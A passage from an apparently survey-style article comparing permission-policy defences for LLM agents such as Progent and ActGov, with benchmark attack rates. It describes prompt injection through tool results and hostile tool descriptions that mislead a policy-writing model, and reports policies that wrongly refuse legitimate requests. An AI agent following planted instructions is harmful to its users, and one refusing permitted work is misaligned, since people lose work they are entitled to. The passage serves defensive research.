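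A company using Progent can add permanent rules that override the ones the model writes, but each rule has to name its tool. Progent checks any call that these rules don't cover against the model's policy, so the permanent rules can't exclude a tool the company doesn't know about. To exclude such tools, the company would have to decide separately which tools to approve and keep the rest off the list that the policy-writing model reads.

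### When the model that writes the policy is misled

A model writing a rule for a new tool usually learns what the tool does from the description supplied by the tool's author. Shi and colleagues assume that an attacker can plant text in what tools return, but they treat the tool list as trusted. Trusting the list is reasonable for tools the company has reviewed, but not for a tool from an unfamiliar server. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) found that attackers can use one tool's description to make an agent misuse other tools. The description of a hostile PDF converter might similarly lead the policy-writing model to loosen the rules for email, and the solver wouldn't catch this in the first policy.

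Progent's results on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, suggest that the risk is real. The attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, but most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell the two kinds apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. When people who had that knowledge wrote the rules, the rate fell to zero.

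Progent has better protection against planted text in a tool's results. Before each update, a model decides, without seeing the result, whether the policy might need to change. A model reads the result and writes new rules only if the answer is yes. The researchers tested three kinds of attack on this process, with every expansion of the policy approved automatically, and the attack success rate rose only slightly. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) objects that a policy drafted from untrusted content still gives attackers a new target.

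The solver also leaves a gap because it checks only whether permissions grow. Suppose the policy lets the assistant email any existing customer. Text planted by a dishonest customer might lead the model to limit the policy to that customer's address. Progent would apply the change automatically because it narrows the policy, leaving the dishonest customer as the only permitted recipient. An attacker could also get the model to remove permissions that the task needs. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) demonstrated this kind of harm in a different system, which learned an overly strict policy from a single attack and then refused legitimate requests.

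*MetaPermit* (2026) points out that even without an attacker, a model may write different policies for similar tasks. An employee's assistant might then be able to send one invoice but not the next.

AgentCap avoids these problems by having a person write the policy, but this takes more work for each new tool. ActGov, built by Zhang and colleagues, is a compromise. A model drafts the rules before the agent goes into use, a solver checks them against fixed safety requirements, and an administrator reviews them. Nothing the agent reads later can change the rules. A model still has to judge some facts about each call, such as whether an address came from an untrusted source, and it could be misled.

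*ToolFence* (2026) has a model decide on each call directly and instructs it to refuse when unsure, so refusal is the default only when the model has doubts. Progent instead refuses any call that matches no rule, however confident the model is.

### Tests with unfamiliar tools

The AgentDojo and AgentDyn results above, and ToolGuardian's results on calls, come from fixed sets of tools. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* that every tool comes from a trusted development kit, which rules out hostile new tools.

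A fixed set of tools also makes approvals look rarer than they might be in practice. Only 6% of the policy updates in Progent's tests were expansions. Every new tool an agent wants to use during a task requires an expansion, so an agent that often finds new tools would need approval more often.

ActGov's transfer test comes closest to covering unfamiliar tools. Zhang and colleagues developed policies on one benchmark and applied them to the other, using DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent.

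| Tested on | No defence | Policy developed on the same benchmark | Policy developed on the other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, tasks completed without an attack | 76.7% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| AgentDyn, attack success rate | 8.6% | 0.7% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, tasks completed without an attack | 87.8% | 75.5% | 22.4% |
| AgentDojo, attack success rate | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |

The unfamiliar policies stopped every attack, but mainly by refusing most of what the agent tried to do. The two benchmarks share applications such as email and banking, so the agent's situation was not entirely new. With completely new tools, the agent might complete even fewer tasks under these policies.

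Zhang and colleagues leave unseen tools to future work. A direct test would add useful and hostile tools mid-task and count how many of each the policy allowed.
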